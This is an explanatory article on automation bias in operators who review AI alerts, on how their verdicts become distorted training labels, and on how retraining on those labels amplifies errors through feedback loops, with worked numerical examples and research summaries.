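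Whether the alerts improve operators' verdicts overall depends on the mix of cases. Seeing the output raised the share of alerts that operators confirmed by 15 percentage points for both false and true alerts. In a month with 490 false alerts and 140 true ones, that adds about 74 wrong confirmations and 21 right ones. If missing an event is ten times as harmful as responding to a false alert, the extra confirmations benefit the organisation overall. Its training data may still get worse, because it gains 74 wrong labels and only 21 right ones, and a wrong label affects training just as much when the response did little harm.

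The auditor should also have some operators judge each case twice without seeing the output, to measure how often people change their minds on a second look. The procedure probably still underestimates deference in everyday work, because people who have committed to a verdict are less easily swayed. To avoid this bias, the auditor can randomly assign operators to judge the same cases either with the model's output visible from the start or with no output.

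Some operators estimate a probability or a quantity instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. In that case the auditor can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate)

If an engineer first puts the chance of a breakdown at 20%, sees that the model puts it at 60%, and settles on 40%, the weight on the model's estimate is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the engineer ignored the model, and 1 means that the engineer adopted its estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found an average of about 0.3 for advice in general, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk that found 0.54. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first one. A high weight can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates is often a good strategy, but it is more worrying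 if the weight is just as high when the system is wrong.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

One way to protect operators from wrong outputs is selective prediction, which hides the outputs most likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the operator. Researchers have usually tested it in simulations, which assume that people who get no prediction decide exactly as they would without AI.

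Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians. The clinicians read case files of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause the condition, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with a model that scored the likelihood of each cause. For a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, the software hid the wrong scores and said that the model was deferring to the clinician.

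These were the results for the causes that the model got wrong, along with a few correct predictions that the experimenters withheld to make the test more realistic:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but not given it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated almost all of the extra needless treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Overall accuracy recovered only partly, although the remaining seven-point gap from the unaided result was not statistically significant. The experimenters got even this result by using the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, which no working system could do.

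The clinicians had confirmed in advance that they understood a deferral did not indicate whether the model had predicted the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that they may have taken it as a "no" anyway, or that the scores still on display drew their attention to other causes. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to compare these groups reliably, but practice with such tools might help.

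Alert systems raise no alert in most cases, so operators have even more reason to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. An organisation that suppresses doubtful alerts should therefore test whether operators become worse at finding the events those alerts would have flagged than they would be with no system.

### When tired operators also defer

A tired operator can save effort by dismissing an alert without reading it or by confirming it without checking it, and which is easier depends on the alert. A hurried security analyst might show alert fatigue by closing a batch of familiar low-severity alerts without opening them, then show automation bias a few minutes later by accepting the suggested grade on a high-scoring incident because investigating it properly would take an hour.

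The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, time pressure didn't make experts switch to wrong answers more often, but it did make them rely more on the AI, and their mistakes were larger when they switched. Earlier studies cited in that paper disagree about whether time pressure increases or decreases reliance on automation. Lyell and Coiera link automation bias to the mental effort that a decision requires, which suggests monitoring how much effort each alert takes to judge as well as how many alerts there are.

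The effort of recording a verdict also affects which verdict people give. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check carbon emission figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more of the wrong figures when they had to correct any figure they marked as wrong. By the same logic, tired operators will probably confirm more false alerts if the alert tool requires a written reason for every dismissal but accepts a confirmation with one click. They will probably dismiss more real events if confirming an alert opens a long incident form.

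The overloaded team in the example reads about 93 true alerts and 327 false ones and closes the rest unread as false. At the confirmation rates above, operators record 84 real events correctly and 98 false alerts as real. The total of 182 recorded events looks plausible for a month with 200 real ones, but more than half of them never happened. The records also omit 116 real events: 60 that the model didn't flag, 47 in unread alerts and 9 that operators read and dismissed.

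Wrong confirmations and wrong dismissals partly cancel out in the total number of confirmed alerts, so managers have to look at them separately. If most of the very short reviews in the log end in dismissal for one type of alert and in confirmation for another, operators are probably dismissing some alerts and confirming others without checking them properly.

### Testing the remedies

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to judge a case before seeing its recommendation. This is harder to arrange in an alert queue, because operators know that the model flagged every case. The organisation can hide the score and any suggested verdict until the operator has made a first judgement, and mix some unflagged cases into the queue. If one review in ten were of an unflagged case, the team in the example would spend seven of its 70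 hours on these cases and read 42 fewer alerts, about nine of them real. An organisation might accept that trade-off for a few weeks to measure deference, or permanently for its most serious alerts, but a busy team may not have time to do this for everything.

Explaining the model's output is less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also finds no consistent benefit. In the radiography experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw heatmaps as well as the AI's decision. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right but fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). For a maintenance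 engineer, a link to the sensor reading that set off an alert may be more useful than a paragraph about why the model raised it.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, nor telling students that they must check each instruction significantly reduced omission or commission errors. Teaching students about both types of error reduced only commission errors. In a test soon after this training, students still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

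General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that compared doctors who received wrong recommendations from a language model with doctors who received error-free ones. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that the doctors showed significant automation bias. Training that includes wrong alerts from the organisation's own system might work better, and measuring deference before and after the training could test this.

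Evidence on whether accountability helps is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful pilots anyway. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment either. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else, and sceptics caught more of the errors. Staffing a review team with sceptics might therefore reduce wrong confirmations, but the organisation would need to check that they didn't also reject more true alerts.

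Operators' own accounts of whether they checked an alert are an unreliable measure of deference. When pilots in a study by Mosier and colleagues described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" seeing evidence they had expected, even though it had not been there. A log of whether an operator opened the underlying data before recording a verdict is better evidence, though it doesn't show how carefully the operator read the data.

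## Turning verdicts into labels: what operators' records leave out and get wrong

An alert tool typically offers the operator two choices, "real" and "false", and the organisation trains its next model on the operator's choice. The stored label is the same whether the operator picked "false" after twenty minutes of investigation or to clear the queue at the end of a shift.

In Ndichu and colleagues' notation, an analyst's label can also be empty, but a database that allows only "real" and "false" cannot store that value.

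### What a stored verdict can mean

| What happened | Usual label | Value as evidence of the true state |
|---|---|---|
| The operator checked the case and found an event | Real | Good, apart from honest mistakes |
| The operator checked the case and found nothing | False | Good, apart from honest mistakes |
| The operator or a script closed the alert unread | False | None |
| The operator confirmed the alert without checking it | Real | None beyond the model's own score |
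| The event was real but not worth acting on | Often false | Wrong about the event, right about the response |

The case in the last row is common in security work. The dismissals and escalations that Chen and colleagues used as labels record whether someone should act, not whether an attack took place. Because the standard for acting keeps shifting, they rebuild their data from recent alerts at each update instead of adding to the old set. When they tested their agent on later alerts of four types, its recall stayed at 100% for three types and fell to 81% for the fourth. With these labels, the drop could mean that the agent missed attacks or that the analysts had changed their minds about what to escalate.

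An alert tool can avoid much of this confusion by having operators record separately whether the event was real and whether it needed a response. Microsoft's third grade, "benign positive", partly makes this distinction.

An alert's label may also come from a verdict on a different alert. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, a system that clusters similar sequences of security events so that analysts can label each cluster instead of each event. It cut analysts' workload by about 90% in its evaluation. However, if an analyst labels a cluster of 50 events after looking at three of them, 47 of the labels added to the database are guesses. One mistake can also give all 50 events the same wrong label.

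### Cases that never received a verdict

In the example system, 9,370 of the month's 10,000 cases raise no alert, so no operator judges them. This is a selective labels problem, in which people learn the true state of only the cases that someone chose to examine. Researchers in diagnostic medicine have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test.

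The usual solution is to store unexamined cases as negatives, as card companies do with payments that nobody disputes. This is correct for 9,310 of the 9,370 cases. The other 60 are the events the model missed, and the database now holds them as normal cases.

Leaving out the unexamined cases avoids those 60 wrong labels, but the organisation can no longer calculate recall, because it has no record of events outside the alert queue. The new model also learns only from cases that the old model scored highly, although it will have to score every case.

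If the score alone decides which cases people examine, the flagged cases are at least a fair sample of cases with similar data. That stops being true when people also examine cases for reasons the model has no data on. Suppose 1,000 machines have normal sensor readings, and 20 of them have a cracked housing that no sensor measures. Engineers walking past can sometimes hear the crack, so they inspect 10 of the 20. They also inspect 49 of the 980 sound machines for unrelated reasons. In general:

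odds of a crack among inspected machines = odds among all machines × (share of cracked machines inspected / share of sound machines inspected)

Here the odds of a crack rise tenfold, from 20:980 to 10:49. About 17% of inspected machines have a crack, compared with 1% of uninspected ones. Suppose that cracks are equally common among machines with alarming readings, and that engineers inspect all of those. The records will then show a crack in 2% of them. A model trained only on inspected machines would learn that a cracked housing is about eight times as likely when the readings look normal.

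*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) derives this effect and looks for it in heart patients. Doctors can confirm a blocked heart artery only with an invasive test, and they choose whom to test partly on symptoms and blood results that don't appear in an electrocardiogram (ECG). The researchers trained three ECG models on tested patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. The models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients, but 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance, when predicting serious heart events within 30 days among untested patients.

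The two AUCs measure different outcomes, since untested patients had no artery diagnosis to compare with, but that can't explain the whole drop. In the untested group, models trained only on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG reached 0.68 to 0.71, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.31. Organisations that add walk-in discoveries to their training data should therefore record how each case was found and be especially careful with events that don't show up in the model's inputs.

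### Apparent and true accuracy

The next table compares the true figures in the worked example with those the organisation would calculate from operator labels if it stored every case without a confirmed alert as a negative. As before, operators confirm 90% of the true alerts they read and 30% of the false ones.

| | True state | Labels when operators read every alert | Labels when a third are closed unread |
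|---|---|---|---|
| Cases recorded as events | 200 | 273 | 182 |
| Real events among them | 200 | 126 | 84 |
| Non-events among them | 0 | 147 | 98 |
| Real events stored as negatives | 0 | 74 | 116 |
| Model's precision | 22% | 43% | 29% |
| Model's recall | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Model's false positive rate | 5% | 3.7% | 4.6% |

A case can enter the records as an event only if the model flagged it, so recall calculated from those records is 100%, however many events the model missed.

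Apparent AUC is inflated for the same reason. When operators read every alert, all 273 recorded events scored above the threshold, while 9,370 of the 9,727 recorded negatives scored below it. The apparent AUC, which is the probability that a recorded event scores higher than a recorded negative, is therefore at least 0.96. With a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, the model's true AUC could be as low as 0.67.

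Apparent precision depends on how operators behave:

apparent precision = true precision × share of true alerts confirmed + (1 − true precision) × wrong-confirmation rate

With every alert read, this is 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.3, or 43%. Even a useless model would look respectable by this measure. If it flagged 630 cases at random, about 13 would be real events. Operators with the same habits would confirm about 11 of those and 185 of the others, for an apparent precision of 31% when the true figure is 2%. (Real operators would probably reject more of these alerts, because randomly chosen cases look less like events.)

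When operators leave a third of the alerts unread, apparent precision falls from 43% to 29%. The lower figure is closer to the true precision, but only because the unread alerts happen to offset most of the wrong confirmations. If the organisation hired enough staff to clear the backlog, apparent precision would return to 43% without any change to the model, and a manager might conclude that the model had improved.

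The overall error rate of the labels does not help either. The team that reads every alert stores 221 wrong labels in 10,000 and the overloaded team stores 214, so both sets are about 98% correct. But the overloaded team's data contain only 84 of the 200 real events as positives, against 126 for the other team, and real events are the scarce examples that matter most for training a model.

An organisation that knows how often its operators confirm true and false alerts can solve the formula for true precision, but the answer is sensitive to those rates. If the organisation believed that its operators confirmed 25% of false alerts when they really confirmed 30%, it would estimate a precision of 28% instead of 22%. It has to measure the rates on cases whose true state has been established independently, and they apply only to operators working under similar conditions.

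### Labels made with a suggestion in view

The worked example assumes that operators add no events of their own. In practice they can, and seeing the model's output affects how often they do. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians mark the medical terms in patients' notes and match each one to an entry in a vocabulary of over 400,000 concepts. In the second stage, most clinicians received notes in which software had already marked about three-quarters of the terms, and 85% of its labels were correct.

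The clinicians corrected most of the wrong labels. The median clinician accepted 17% of them unchanged, although one accepted only 8% and another 58%. Clinicians who had done well without suggestions were no better at rejecting wrong ones. Some of the errors they missed were easy to spot. For example, ten clinicians accepted the label "persistence" for a patient with a persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines the term as mental perseverance.

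Clinicians who received suggestions were less thorough with terms that the software had left unmarked. The median clinician with suggestions marked 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for the median clinician without them. Only three clinicians worked without suggestions, but a similar difference appears when each clinician is compared with their own work in the first stage. Those who received suggestions marked 12% fewer of these terms on average than before, while the others marked 4% more. In the exit survey, clinicians who had received suggestions said these had made the remaining terms easier to mark.

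Suggestions still slightly raised the overall share of terms that clinicians labelled correctly. Levy and colleagues conclude that suggestions may be useful when people use the labels directly, but risky when the labels are used to train a model, because the model most needs to learn the terms that the software missed. In an alert system, those terms correspond to the 60 unflagged events.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's apparent performance rises when it is judged against labels from people who saw its suggestions. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had chosen. Workers who saw GPT-4's tags chose 81% to 87% of them,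 depending on how the screen displayed them.

GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text, although its tags were identical in both cases. The suggestions also didn't save time.

Themes in a conversation are partly a matter of opinion, so nobody can say that the second set of labels was wrong, and experts judging a factual question might defer to the model less often. But the experiment undermines the common practice of checking label quality by asking several people and seeing whether they agree. All five workers endorsed 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, but 38% when the screen highlighted those tags in advance. Two operators may likewise agree because they both saw the same alert.

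Some organisations collect feedback separately from the operator's main decision. In Moscow, radiologists reading mammograms could click "agree" or "disagree" on the output of an AI system. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) reports 8,406 responses from 33 radiologists, 79% of them "agree". The system had processed about 593,000 examinations, so the responses cover at most 1.4%. Responding was voluntary, and radiologists may have clicked more often when the output annoyed or impressed them. A "disagree" doesn't show whether the system missed a cancer, raised a false alarm or drew a box in the wrong place.

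Vasilev and colleagues treat these clicks as a preliminary measure of agreement. They assessed diagnostic accuracy on a separate set of 100 mammograms, with biopsies to confirm the cancers. An expert also reviewed a random sample each month, at first 20 examinations and later 80. The review score dropped when a different expert took over, and the researchers attribute the drop to that change. Any log of labels should therefore record who gave each one.

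### Verdicts drafted by a language model

Language models can now investigate an alert and draft a verdict for the operator to approve or edit. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in a university's security centre. Their tool searched logs and outside databases, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. They kept both the draft and the report the analyst filed, so they could compare the two for 108 alerts handled by six analysts.

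Analysts reused some or all of the machine-written draft's text in 91% of the reports, but they kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. They usually either kept a draft nearly whole or rewrote it. The final reports are mostly machine-written text and don't show which verdicts came from the analyst.

Some of the changes added knowledge the tool lacked. Of 40 alerts it labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of these involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. In seven cases, analysts changed the tool's draft verdict from "malicious" to "benign". Banstola and colleagues found that the tool had clearly erred in one of these cases and judged that either verdict was reasonable in the other six.

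Analysts also deleted the tool's stated uncertainty from 26 reports. A model trained on the filed verdicts would treat a marginal case like an obvious one, though the analysts may have had good reason to be sure. The 67% agreement does not measure accuracy. Banstola and colleagues caution that the tool's reasoning influenced the analysts, so they were not independent judges of it. Analysts also chose which alerts to give the tool, and only experienced analysts had access.

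In other settings, people edit drafts much more heavily. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the replies to patients that language models drafted, and edited nearly all of those they used. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

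Assistance can also improve verdicts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that cites the relevant passages in court files. Reviewers who used it were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those who didn't. The citations may explain part of the gain. For training data, however, the pattern of the remaining errors matters as well as their number, because mistakes that repeat the model's own are likely to do more harm than the same number of scattered ones.

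Asking for a verdict before showing the model's output also preserves an independent label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled speakers' attributes in multilingual text, did this and then had an expert review cases where the annotators and the language model disagreed. The review was worthwhile because the model caught examples that people had overlooked. An alert tool that works this way should store both the initial and the reviewed verdict, because overwriting the first destroys the independent label.

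### Feeding analysts' decisions back into detectors

If analysts keep dismissing one type of alert, a security centre can use their verdicts to adjust the detector so that it raises fewer of them. Some commercial products already do something similar, but Ndichu and colleagues found that research has only partly worked out how to feed verdicts back into detectors. They say the field lacks a formal interface for turning verdicts into detector settings that auditors can inspect. Of the 87 core studies in their survey, only nine used real alert data or took place in a working security centre.

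One of the two dangers they warn of is suppression drift, in which the system gradually hides more than it should. Suppose analysts dismiss 200 alerts about logins at unusual hours, many without reading them, and the detector stops raising such alerts. If a later login of this kind is an intrusion, analysts won't see an alert and so can't correct the mistake.

The other danger is that an attacker could exploit the loop by triggering harmless alerts of one type for weeks, waiting for analysts' dismissals to suppress that type, and then carrying out a real attack that would trigger the same alerts. To limit both risks, a centre could base suppression only on alerts that an analyst can be shown to have checked, put an expiry date on every suppression rule, and keep showing analysts a small share of the suppressed alerts.

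Statistical methods can learn from few or unreliable labels, but Ndichu and colleagues point out that labels made by tired analysts may contain the very biases these methods are supposed to correct. The largest public collection of alerts they list, Microsoft's GUIDE, has about a million incidents with analysts' grades, but it doesn't include how long each decision took, which searches the analyst ran or which sources they consulted. Outside researchers therefore can't use it to separate verdicts that followed an investigation from those that didn't.

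### What to log

An organisation that runs its own alert tool can record most of this information automatically. It is much harder to reconstruct later.

| What to log | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Score and threshold, for every case including those without an alert | Which cases had a chance of receiving a verdict |
| Model version | Which model's output could have influenced the label |
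| Whether the system displayed the alert and the operator opened it | Whether "false" means dismissed or unread |
| Any suggested grade, explanation or draft on the screen, and when it appeared | Whether the operator judged the case independently |
| Time between opening the alert and recording the verdict | Whether the operator had time to check |
| Evidence consulted, including searches that found nothing | What the verdict rests on |
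| Reason for closing: no event, real but harmless, already handled, duplicate, or no time | Whether the verdict concerns the event or the response |
| Who or what closed the alert, and whether the verdict covered a group | Whether the label came from a person's judgement of that case |

The log of evidence matters for automated investigators as well as people. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examined five ways of using language models to triage security alerts. The models dismissed a real attack in 602 cases, and in 211 of those the investigation had retrieved no records. An empty search result is evidence of safety only if the search covered the right data, so the log should contain the query as well as the result. In one approach, the model reviewed its own answers and reversed 95 verdicts, 74 of them without retrieving anything new.

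With these records, the organisation can give each label a status before anyone trains on it. For the overloaded team in the example, it could use the log to change the 210 unread alerts and the 9,370 cases without an alert from "false" to "no verdict". Only nine real events would then carry a "false" label, instead of 116. The 98 wrong confirmations would remain, although the time and evidence logs might show which ones the operator didn't check. The organisation should be careful about deleting quick verdicts, because experienced operators are fast on easy cases, and the remaining sample would be weighted towards hard ones.

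Operators have to supply the reason for closing an alert, but most of the log requires nothing from them. Asking for detailed corrections as well can change how people see the system, as Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. In an image-recognition task, participants who corrected the system's mistakes by redrawing boxes trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than participants who only marked each output right or wrong, even though its accuracy was the same for both groups. The effect did not appear in a text task where the corrections were more a matter of opinion. An organisation that introduces a detailed correction form should therefore record the date, because operators may start to judge alerts differently from then on.

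## Retraining on operator labels: how a model learns to predict its own alerts

With a good alert log, an organisation can exclude unread alerts from its training data, but most wrong confirmations remain. Operators can wrongly confirm only cases the model flagged, so these errors all lie above the alert threshold, and a model retrained on them partly learns where the old threshold was.

### A jump at the old threshold

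Take another made-up system, which sends an alert whenever it puts the probability of an event at 5% or more. Here are the cases that score just below and just above that threshold:

| | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 300 | 300 |
| Real events | 12 (4%) | 20 (7%) |
| Cases with a positive label | 0 (0%) | 102 (34%) |

Operators confirm 18 of the 20 real events in the upper group, along with 84 of the 280 false alerts. Nobody reviews the lower group, so the database stores all 300 of its cases as negatives. The true rate of events is 4% in the lower group and 7% in the upper group, but the labelled rate is 0% in the lower group and 34% in the upper.

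A flexible enough model will learn that jump, even without the old threshold as an input. The old model calculated its scores from the same inputs, so the new model can in effect reconstruct which cases had an alert. It will then score the upper group at about 34% and the lower group near zero.

As a result, the organisation loses much of its control over alert volume. If it raises the threshold to 20% to remove false alarms, the upper group stays in the queue, even though 93% of its alerts are false. If it lowers the threshold to 2% to catch more events, the 12 events in the lower group still don't appear. A routine comparison of the model's probabilities with the labels won't reveal the problem, because the model predicts 34% and operators confirm 34%.

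### Why these errors are hard to find

In their 2022 paper on error amplification, Adam and colleagues reduce the mechanism to a rule for how each case gets its label:

- If the event is real, the label is positive.
- If there is no event but the model flags the case, the label is positive with probability p and negative otherwise.
- If there is no event and no alert, the label is negative.

When operators supply the labels, p is the share of false alerts they confirm, which is 0.3 in the example. If they accept every alert, p is 1. The rule leaves out missed events and true alerts that operators dismiss, so it describes the upper group but not the lower one.

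The damage depends on how rare events are. If 1% of cases are real events and the model has a 1% false positive rate, operators who accept every alert will add almost as many wrong positive labels as there are real events. If 99% of cases were events, the same false positive rate would put wrong positive labels on only 0.01% of cases.

Adam and colleagues also tested three methods of finding the wrong labels. Two estimate whether the model would do better without a given case, and the third picks the positive cases with the lowest scores. On an income dataset, all three found randomly placed errors better than chance. Errors caused by the model were harder to find, and on a credit-risk dataset none of the methods beat chance. These tests used small samples of 200 cases, but there is good reason to expect the result.

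Random errors stand out because similar cases contradict them. If a clerk mislabelled 84 of 10,000 non-events at random, a group of 280 would typically contain two or three wrong labels. In the upper group above, 84 of the 280 non-events are mislabelled, and these 84 outnumber the confirmed real events by more than four to one. A wrong confirmation also matches the prediction of the model that caused it, so a search for labels that contradict the model will miss it.

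Like Microsoft's comparisons of its triage models, a test against operators' labels can miss these errors. According to *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024), when people use predictions heavily and follow them closely, the gap between the predictions and the recorded values can shrink towards zero because the model is learning from its own earlier output. A team that tracked only this gap would conclude that the model was improving.

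### Where repeated retraining leads

If operators wrongly confirmed alerts at a constant rate, the upper group's labels would stay at 34% positive however often the organisation retrained the model, so the error would be large but stable. The error grows if operators trust higher scores more than lower ones.

Suppose the alert tool displays the score, and each additional 10 percentage points leads operators to confirm another 5% of the false alerts. The first retraining raises the displayed score for the upper group from 7% to 34%. Operators then confirm 44% of the false alerts instead of 30%, so 47% of the group get a positive label. The next retraining raises the score to 47%, and the share labelled positive rises to 53%. The increases get smaller each time, and the score settles at about 58%, although the true rate is still 7%. Further retraining doesn't change the score, because it now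 matches the share of alerts that operators confirm.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such processes. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Writing θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise while that model is in use, they describe retraining as repeated risk minimisation:

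θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(current))

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. The 58% model is stable in this sense.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For a model that estimates one probability and minimises squared error, γ/β is 1. The condition is then that raising the displayed score by one point raises the share of positive labels by less than one point. In the example, the share rises by 0.47 points, so each retraining roughly halves the remaining distance to 58%.

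Retraining can converge to a disastrous result. If operators' confidence in the score were twice as strong, ε would be 0.93, just inside the limit, but after three retrainings they would be confirming every false alert in the group. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the conditions fails. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes newer results that do not require these conditions, because they find a stable mixture of several models instead of a single stable model.

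A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, every stable model is close to the model that performs best on the data it produces. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which too few of those conditions hold, and retraining converges to the only stable model, which is the worst available.

The reassuring result is also less useful for operator labels than for loans. If a bank's prediction causes a customer to default, the default is real, so the prediction is accurate. But an alert can lead an operator to confirm an event that never happened, which changes only the record. A model can then perform very well on the data it produces simply because operators agree with it.

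### Simulations on intensive-care records

The 2020 study by Adam and colleagues simulated this kind of loop on the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. The models predicted death, which was the outcome of about 10% of the stays. The simulation went as follows:

1. Train a model and set its threshold so that the false positive rate is 20%.
2. Score a new batch of patients. Whenever the model wrongly predicts death and the simulated clinician follows it, change the patient's label from survival to death.
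3. Update the model with the new labels, and reset the threshold to give a 20% false positive rate according to the labels collected so far.
4. Test the model on separate patients whose labels are untouched, then repeat with the next batch.

In one version, they shuffled the records and updated a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, up to 50 times. When clinicians followed every prediction, the false positive rate kept rising with each update, while the AUC stayed about the same. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, so a threshold with a 20% false positive rate still existed, but choosing the threshold using the contaminated labels no longer found it.

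Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 non-events and all 200 are labelled positive, leaving 800 labelled negative. To get a false positive rate of 20% among those 800, the team lowers the threshold until the model flags another 160. The true rate, across all 1,000 non-events, is then 36%. A second round raises it to 49%. The rate grew differently in the simulation because new patients arrived in each batch and the original data were clean. Adam and colleagues found that leaving the threshold alone made the effect stronger.

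AUC doesn't always stay stable. In tests that kept the records in date order and used random forests, which combine many decision trees, a model updated on contaminated labels had a lower AUC than one that was never updated. The model that was never updated did much worse than one updated on clean labels. Even so, a steady AUC was not evidence that the labels were good.

The data used for each update also affected how fast the false positive rate grew. It grew fastest when the team adjusted the model using only the latest batch, and refitting the model on the past year alone was also among the worst options. The rate grew more slowly when each update included the original training data. Earlier research on the same hospital's records had recommended refitting on the past year because models refitted this way adapt quickly to new record-keeping systems, but they adapt just as readily to wrong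 labels.

In 2022 simulations by Adam and colleagues, more flexible models sometimes deteriorated faster. With an initial false positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers got worse much faster than logistic regression, although it performed better when labels were clean and plentiful. At 10%, the size of the model made no clear difference. The faster deterioration fits the score-band example, since a simple model can't reproduce a sharp jump as closely as a flexible one.

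### How clinicians' trust changed the result

In the 2020 simulations, clinicians with constant trust followed the model a fixed share of the time, between 50% and 90%, and otherwise used their own judgement. Lower trust substantially slowed the rise in false positives. Clinicians' own false positive rate mattered much less, with similar results at 1% and 20%.

Clinicians with conditional trust relied on the model less as it got worse:

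trust = 1 − the model's false positive rate

Operators would follow a model with a 20% false positive rate in 80% of cases, and one with a 60% rate in only 40%. Following the model less often as its false positive rate rose slowed the deterioration of XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, but didn't help the random forest.

The difference came from the patients used to calculate trust. Adam and colleagues measured the false positive rate on the original training patients because those patients' labels were clean. For the random forest, they had to raise the threshold quickly to keep the false positive rate at 20% on all the data collected so far. The higher threshold produced fewer false alarms among the original patients, so clinicians' trust rose even as the model got worse for new patients. XGBoost's threshold stayed fairly steady, so as the model got worse, it produced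 more false alarms among the original patients and trust fell.

An organisation could make the same mistake by telling operators how well the model performs on an old benchmark. Even the successful version of conditional trust optimistically assumes that clinicians know the model's true false positive rate. Operators who wrongly confirm alerts will underestimate that rate and may therefore trust the model more.

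The 2022 study compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels. In one, the model had a false positive rate of 20%, but clinicians accepted only half of its false positives. In the other, a higher threshold cut the false positive rate to 10%, and clinicians accepted all of them. Both produced about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the first model deteriorated less. Its clinicians corrected errors throughout the range of scores, whereas the higher threshold removed only the errors with scores near the bottom of that range. This suggests that careful operators can improve the training data more than the number of errors they correct would imply.

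Real operators probably don't correct errors this evenly. They are more likely to reject the obvious false alerts and confirm those that resemble real events, so the remaining errors are clustered. All these simulations also flip labels by rule, without showing alerts to real clinicians. They estimate how a given amount of deference would affect a model, but not how much deference there is in a hospital. The rates of deference that Goddard and colleagues found in medical studies were far below the simulations' worst case, in which clinicians adopt every prediction.

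### Keeping amplification within bounds

Some feedback loops stay under control even after many updates. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a system that adds m independently labelled cases and k cases labelled by the current model to its training data in each round. They measured bias as the gap between how often the model predicts a label and how often that label truly occurs. They proved that

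bias after any number of rounds ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

where δ is the largest gap that training can introduce between the share of a label in the training data and its share in the model's predictions. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger, and that the mix of incoming cases stays the same.

The bias can't exceed twice δ if half of the new labels are independent, or five times δ if a fifth are. A steady supply of independent labels therefore limits the bias, but the limit is useful only if δ is small.

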